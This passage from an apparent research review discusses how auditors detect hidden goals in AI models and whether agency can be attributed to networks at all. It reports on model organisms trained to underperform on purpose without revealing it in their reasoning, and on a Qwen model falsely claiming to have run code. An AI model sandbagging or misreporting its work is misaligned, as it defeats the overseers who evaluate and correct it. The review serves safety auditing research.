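Training a hidden goal into a model can also make the goal harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it. A model that developed the same strategy by itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, although it might also resist attempts to restore its performance.

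Narrow training can also damage a model, and the damage may hide what an auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* using the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they favour. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The training method could explain both, so this doesn't prove that the damage hid the quirks. Wang and colleagues recommend checking every model with a planted behaviour for lost abilities and unnatural output, and testing it on prompts without the trigger to confirm that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed measured whether the behaviour was present but did not fully check for side effects.

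The best evidence that methods can carry over comes from applying one method to both kinds of behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small random share of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context to learn it sooner than one that doesn't. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to tell five models with planted behaviours from their controls, but training 5% of the weights told all five apart.

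They then tried two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15–25% of the adjustable weights brought out nearly as much distress in Gemma as training all of them, but this was not true of two similarly sized models from other developers. A version of Alibaba's Qwen sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of its weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level produced by full training, while the figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs.

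The Gemma result is more persuasive because it compares the same behaviour across models. Qwen's developers had probably trained it not to insult people or recommend drugs, so it might learn those behaviours slowly whether or not it has a hidden tendency towards them. In both cases Kane and colleagues already knew what to look for and had to write examples of it, and they did not test the method in a realistic audit. Neither distress nor false claims about code show that a model is pursuing an outcome. An auditor who suspected an unplanned goal would have to write examples of actions that serve it, and a model that had only a habit of taking those actions, without the goal, might learn from the examples just as quickly.

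## Whether the agency is in the network or in the analysis

If an analyst reports an agent in a network where nobody planted a goal, a sceptic can say that the analyst supplied it. The argument has three premises:

- Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so it is no discovery that a goal fits.
- Several combinations of goal, belief and competence fit the same behaviour, so behaviour can't show which goal a system has.
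- The analyst chooses the variables, the candidate goals and the probe, and other choices might give another result.

The sceptic concludes from three premises that the agent may exist only in the analysis. All three are at least partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to.

### A goal for every behaviour

A program that picks every move uniformly at random is about as far from an agent as a policy can get. Representation theorems in decision theory, such as Savage's, show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality chooses as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues suggest that one could use such a theorem to assign a utility function and a world model even to the random program. The easiest way is to give every outcome the same utility, which makes every policy optimal whatever beliefs we attribute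 to the program. Assigning it a world model in this way doesn't show that it must learn about its world to choose at random.

Deterministic systems allow a less trivial description. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. They pair it with an imagined environment in which an event called "success" can occur, and count the system as optimal if no other has a better chance of achieving success at least once. For every deterministic system, there is an environment in which it is the only optimal one. In that environment, a single departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible from then on. Jirpy, the maze-solving network, is deterministic because it always writes its most probable next square, so there is a goal for which its paths, including those through walls, are the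 only optimal behaviour.

These results rule out any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behavior. They are a weaker objection to tests that check whether a goal predicts it. A goal that gives every outcome the same utility predicts nothing about the next move, so MEG gives the random program a score of zero. A goal tailored to jirpy would predict everything it does, but nobody could write that goal down without already knowing all of jirpy's behavior.

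A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether behaviour can in principle separate agents from non-agents, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. One answer is that their method penalises long descriptions. If a device takes 20 bits to describe, that description has a weight of 2^−20. A goal of the form "do exactly what this device does" also needs about 20 bits, but the doubled penalty on goals gives it a weight of about 2^−40. The method therefore favours the device description by about a million to one. But the analyst chose to double the penalty, and without the doubling the two descriptions would have roughly equal weight.

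Randomness doesn't rule out a purpose either. For example, a driver might need to take the second of two exits but be unable to tell them apart or remember passing the first. Always exiting would fail, as would never exiting. The driver's best strategy is to exit with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that random behaviour can be the only optimal behaviour for a system with limited memory.

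### One policy, two goals

Even a goal that predicts well may have a rival that predicts equally well. Suppose that a mouse lives in a box with two chambers. At each step it presses one of two levers, and the lever determines which chamber it is in at the next step: left for the left lever, right for the right. The mouse presses the right lever 80% of the time, whichever chamber it is in. Two different goals explain this exactly:

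- The mouse likes pressing the right lever. Each press is worth 1.39, and it doesn't care where it is.
- The mouse likes the right chamber. Each step that it begins there is worth 2.77, and it doesn't care about the levers.

We assume that the mouse discounts the future by half at each step and chooses between options in the noisy way described earlier, so a lead of x in value gives odds of e^x. For the mouse that likes the lever, pressing right has a lead of 1.39, which gives odds of 4 to 1. For the mouse that likes the chamber, pressing right brings a benefit of 2.77 one step later, which is discounted to 1.39, so the odds are again 4 to 1.

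Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the complete set of rewards that fit a policy of this noisy kind:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π is the observed policy, λ sets how noisily the agent chooses, γ is the discount and v can be any function of the state. If v is the same for both chambers, the formula gives the goal of pressing the lever, apart from a constant. If v is 2.77 higher for the right chamber, it gives the goal of being in that chamber. Values in between give a mixture of the two. In general, a reward for n states and k actions has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones, so n remain free.

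Swapping the effects of the levers would separate the two goals. After learning of the swap, a mouse that liked the lever would still press right 80% of the time, while one that liked the chamber would press left 80% of the time. Making the mouse more patient would also separate them. With a discount of 0.9, a mouse that liked the chamber would press right 92% of the time, while one that liked the lever would still press right 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent pursue the same goal under two discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant.

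*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces. In a fixed environment, rewards that differ by a shift in the value of states, like the mouse's two goals, remain indistinguishable however long we watch.

An observer who sees only the best choice learns even less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in all but the smallest problem, with one state and two actions, two rewards can share the same optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently. For example, two mice that both like cheese best will behave identically while there is cheese, even if one prefers bread to apple and the other prefers apple to bread.

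#### Competence

The observer must also assume something about how well the system pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a goal into behaviour a planner, and prove that any goal fits any policy given a suitable planner. For a mouse that always walks to the cheese, the possible descriptions include these:

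- The mouse has no goal, and its planner produces this walk whatever the goal is.
- Each step of the walk earns a reward, and the planner picks the step with the highest immediate reward.
- Each step of the walk earns a penalty, and the planner picks the step with the worst immediate result.

A preference for simple descriptions doesn't rule out these accounts, they argue, because each is hardly longer than a description of the walk itself. A realistic account of the mouse's tastes and mistakes is probably longer. Any realistic account also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the mouse hates cheese and always does the opposite of what it wants. Observing the mouse in more environments won't show which version is right.

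This last ambiguity does not affect predictions of behaviour. A mouse that loves cheese behaves the same in every situation as one that hates cheese but always acts against its own preferences, just as an engineer can write the same controller as maximising a reward or minimising a cost. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to give the mouse what it wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that infer human preferences. The idea that the mouse is rewarded for particular steps, by contrast, can be tested, because such a mouse should take the same steps even if the cheese moves.

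#### Beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an AI system's behaviour can reveal about its beliefs. It starts with strong assumptions in the observer's favour: the system has a causal model of its world, the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the training environment, and the system maximises a utility the observer can see.

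In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients of five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. It now meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that two of the five types have anyway. The AI might hold either of two models, both of which fit the training record perfectly:

| Situation | Recover on treatment 0 | Recover on treatment 1 | AI's choice |
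|---|---|---|---|
| Training record, under either model | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% | 0 |

The record shows how the two types whose blood pressure doesn't change respond, and they give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points. It doesn't show how the other three types, 60% of patients, respond at the new blood pressure. They could add up to 60 points to the lead or subtract up to 60, so the AI could believe the lead is anywhere from −40 to +80 points.

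Data from more environments narrows this range. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The range also widens if the AI pursues a substitute for the observed utility. If that substitute counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, the AI's lead for treatment 1 could be as low as −64 points. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have done equally well.

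This supports the sceptic's premise but weakens the conclusion. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is an agent with definite beliefs, and its behaviour still doesn't determine them. A real agent would therefore produce the same ambiguity that the sceptic takes as a sign that the analyst invented the agent. But the ambiguity does mean that behaviour in one environment isn't enough evidence to attribute one particular goal to a system.

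### Choosing the probe

Looking inside the network might settle some of these questions, but the analyst then has new choices to make. A probe might compute part of the answer itself, so, as Richens and colleagues note, it may be unclear whether a world model is in the network, the probe, or a combination of the two.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. Suppose a probe predicts which quarter of a maze contains the target, and is right 95% of the time. The researcher gives each square one of four labels at random, keeps those labels for all mazes, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the label of the target's square. Nothing in the network's training would have favoured this arbitrary grouping. If the probe still reaches 90%, it can learn almost any grouping, and its accuracy on the quarters is weak evidence of how the network organises targets. If it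 reaches only 30%, where guessing would give 25%, the quarters were probably already easy to read from the network.

A control task shows how much a probe can learn by itself. Li and colleagues instead tested their Othello probe on an untrained network, which helps to show whether training produced the information the probe finds. A control task would be useful for the maps from GPT-OSS-20B, where a non-linear probe did much better than a linear one.

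Neither control shows that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, makes a similar point about the probing studies of 2016 to 2019. Those studies found many kinds of information in activations, but researchers still have to be careful about what its presence implies.

Editing the activations is the usual next step, but it brings back the risk of circular reasoning that Richens and colleagues warn about, because an analyst who assumes that the network will respond sensibly has already assumed that it has a world model.

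The problem is most serious when researchers choose what to edit by its effects. If someone tries a thousand directions in the activations and names one "goal on the left" because it sends the network left, that effect is not further evidence of a goal. The Othello experiments largely avoid this because Li and colleagues fitted their probes to the board but tested the edits on the network's legal moves. Comparison with random edits is another safeguard. In Sokoban, random edits sometimes worked too, so only the extra success of the real edits supports the researchers' reading of the plan.

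### Choosing the frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency as a whole also depends on the analyst's choices. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an analyst must make a separate choice for each condition before judging whether a system meets it, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

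An analyst who attributes goals to a system seems to have to choose which goals count. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the analyst needs a principle that can't be derived from the behaviour alone.

The choice of boundary can also change a formal result, even though the network stays the same. A language model usually picks each word by using a random number generator to sample from its predicted probabilities. If the boundary includes the generator, the system is random, and by McGregor and colleagues' theorem it can't be the only optimal system for any goal. The system is deterministic if the generator is outside the boundary, because the random numbers are then inputs, so there is a goal for which it is the only optimal system.

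Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling them relative. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it against the ground or against another train, but once we have chosen, measurement can show that our claim about the speed is wrong. Physics also has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. No such rules exist yet for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined frames mathematically nor proved their claim. They suggest that we could choose a frame by its predictive or explanatory power. If so, some frames would be better than others, and the choice would not be arbitrary.

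### Systems that behave as if they had goals

Some researchers accept that several descriptions of a system may fit and try to work out which ones do. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask when a machine's internal workings are consistent with an agent's reasoning. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has only partial information about the state of its environment. The analyst, who must know how the machine works, assigns a belief about the environment to each of the machine's internal states. The interpretation is consistent if every input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief matches the one given by Bayes' rule, and if the machine's output is always the best action for its current belief.

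Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1. They interpret the number as the probability that a hidden state is 1 and not 2. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, which is the known solution to a decision problem that Sondik studied in 1978. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives the input 2, the number falls to 0.12. In Sondik's problem, hidden state 1 then has a probability of 0.45 before the input arrives, and the input 2 has a probability of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives

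0.45 × 0.1 / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12.

A second input of 2 lowers the number to about 0.105, and the output switches to 1. If the number had gone to 0.3 after the first input, this interpretation would have failed.

Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so the hidden state doesn't have to exist. This allows a trivial interpretation of any deterministic machine. The analyst can define the hidden state as a copy of the machine's internal state and reward the machine for whatever output it gives, which makes every belief correct and every output optimal. The test can therefore refute a particular interpretation of such a machine, but not the claim that some interpretation exists.

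McGregor and colleagues consider only outward behaviour, which allows more interpretations still. One of their examples works for an automatic beacon on a lifeboat. The beacon's first distress call gets through 90% of the time, and it never receives a reply. If the call got through, a second one can succeed only on channel A. If it didn't, a second one can succeed only on channel B. The beacon makes its second call on channel B, and three analysts explain why:

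- It wants a call to get through, and it believes that the first one failed.
- It believes that the first call probably got through, but another success would add nothing, so it acts for the case in which the call failed.
- It believes that sending anything other than exactly these signals would ruin its chances for ever.

All three goals fit the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal system can always be interpreted in the first way, as updating its beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded, and also in the second way, with ordinary updating. Their framework gives no way to rank the interpretations, though they doubt that the third would ever be useful for a real system. More varied behaviour could help an analyst choose between the first two. If the beacon also needed its battery for something else, an analyst who thought it expected rescue would predict that it would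 stop calling sooner.

### What kind of fact agency might be

Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) gives one answer to the sceptic. A pattern is real if someone could use it to describe data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description has some errors. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A group of five cells called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, someone who knows this can predict that it will have moved 100 squares after 400 steps, without calculating the state of any cell. Gliders don't appear in the rules, but whether the prediction is right doesn't depend on what the observer wants. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in the same way. Two observers might choose different patterns, one shorter and the other more accurate,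 and he sees no need for a further fact about which of them is right.

A realist requires an agent to have internal states that function as beliefs and goals. The best-known argument for this comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its conversation would be a good reason to take the intentional stance, but the machine would not produce its replies by reasoning. A table of moves for every Sokoban level would be similar. Dretske and Jonas, whom McGregor and colleagues cite on this side, hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways like an agent without being one. In practice, however, it is difficult to specify the right internal states. Whether the Sokoban network qualifies, for example, depends on how strict the requirement is, as it did for the definition of a mesa-optimiser.

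A third group rejects the idea that agency belongs to an individual system. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency emerges from social interactions, is inseparable from accountability, and can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. They also point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift the blame for harm from the developer to an opaque network. This is a strong argument about responsibility, since probing a model could not determine who should answer for its actions. It is less helpful for predicting those actions, because editing the Sokoban network's plan will change its route regardless of who is accountable for it.

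### Results that could count against an agent

These positions differ in what they could accept as a refutation:

| Position | Claim about an agent | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's patterns | Its goal gives a short description that predicts it well | A mechanism of similar length predicts new behaviour at least as well |
| Realism | States that represent outcomes cause its choices | Editing or removing those states leaves its choices unchanged |
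| Relational view | Its social setting gives it a role in which it must answer for what it does | Other people or companies answer for everything it does |
| As-if accounts | Its behaviour or workings are consistent with a stated goal and beliefs | It takes an action that is not optimal for them, or a Bayesian update fails |

A single result can therefore refute one claim without refuting another. If Bush and colleagues' edits had never changed a route, a realist would have had to give up the claim that the edited states were the network's plan. Someone who follows Dennett could still have described the network as wanting boxes on targets, because that description would still have predicted its moves. A table of Sokoban moves would satisfy Dennett's test if a description of its goal were much shorter than the table, but a realist would not count the table as an agent.

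Both sides should accept a test that changes the consequences of actions, provided that the system can learn of the change. The analyst has to write down predictions beforehand. In the mouse example, the predictions are that a mouse that likes the right chamber will switch to the left lever after the swap, and that one that likes the right lever will not. If the mouse starts pressing both levers equally often, neither prediction holds.

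The analyst could still defend the claim about the mouse's goal by supposing that the mouse hadn't noticed the swap, which is the kind of excuse Dennett described. To prevent this, the analyst has to state in advance what the mouse knows and how many errors to allow. If an analyst had claimed in this way that the taxi network trained on shortest paths wants to reach its destination and knows the streets, Vafa and colleagues' detours would have refuted the claim, because few of the network's routes were valid once detours became frequent. The detours would not have refuted the claim that the network wants to arrive but has a bad map, which would need a separate test.
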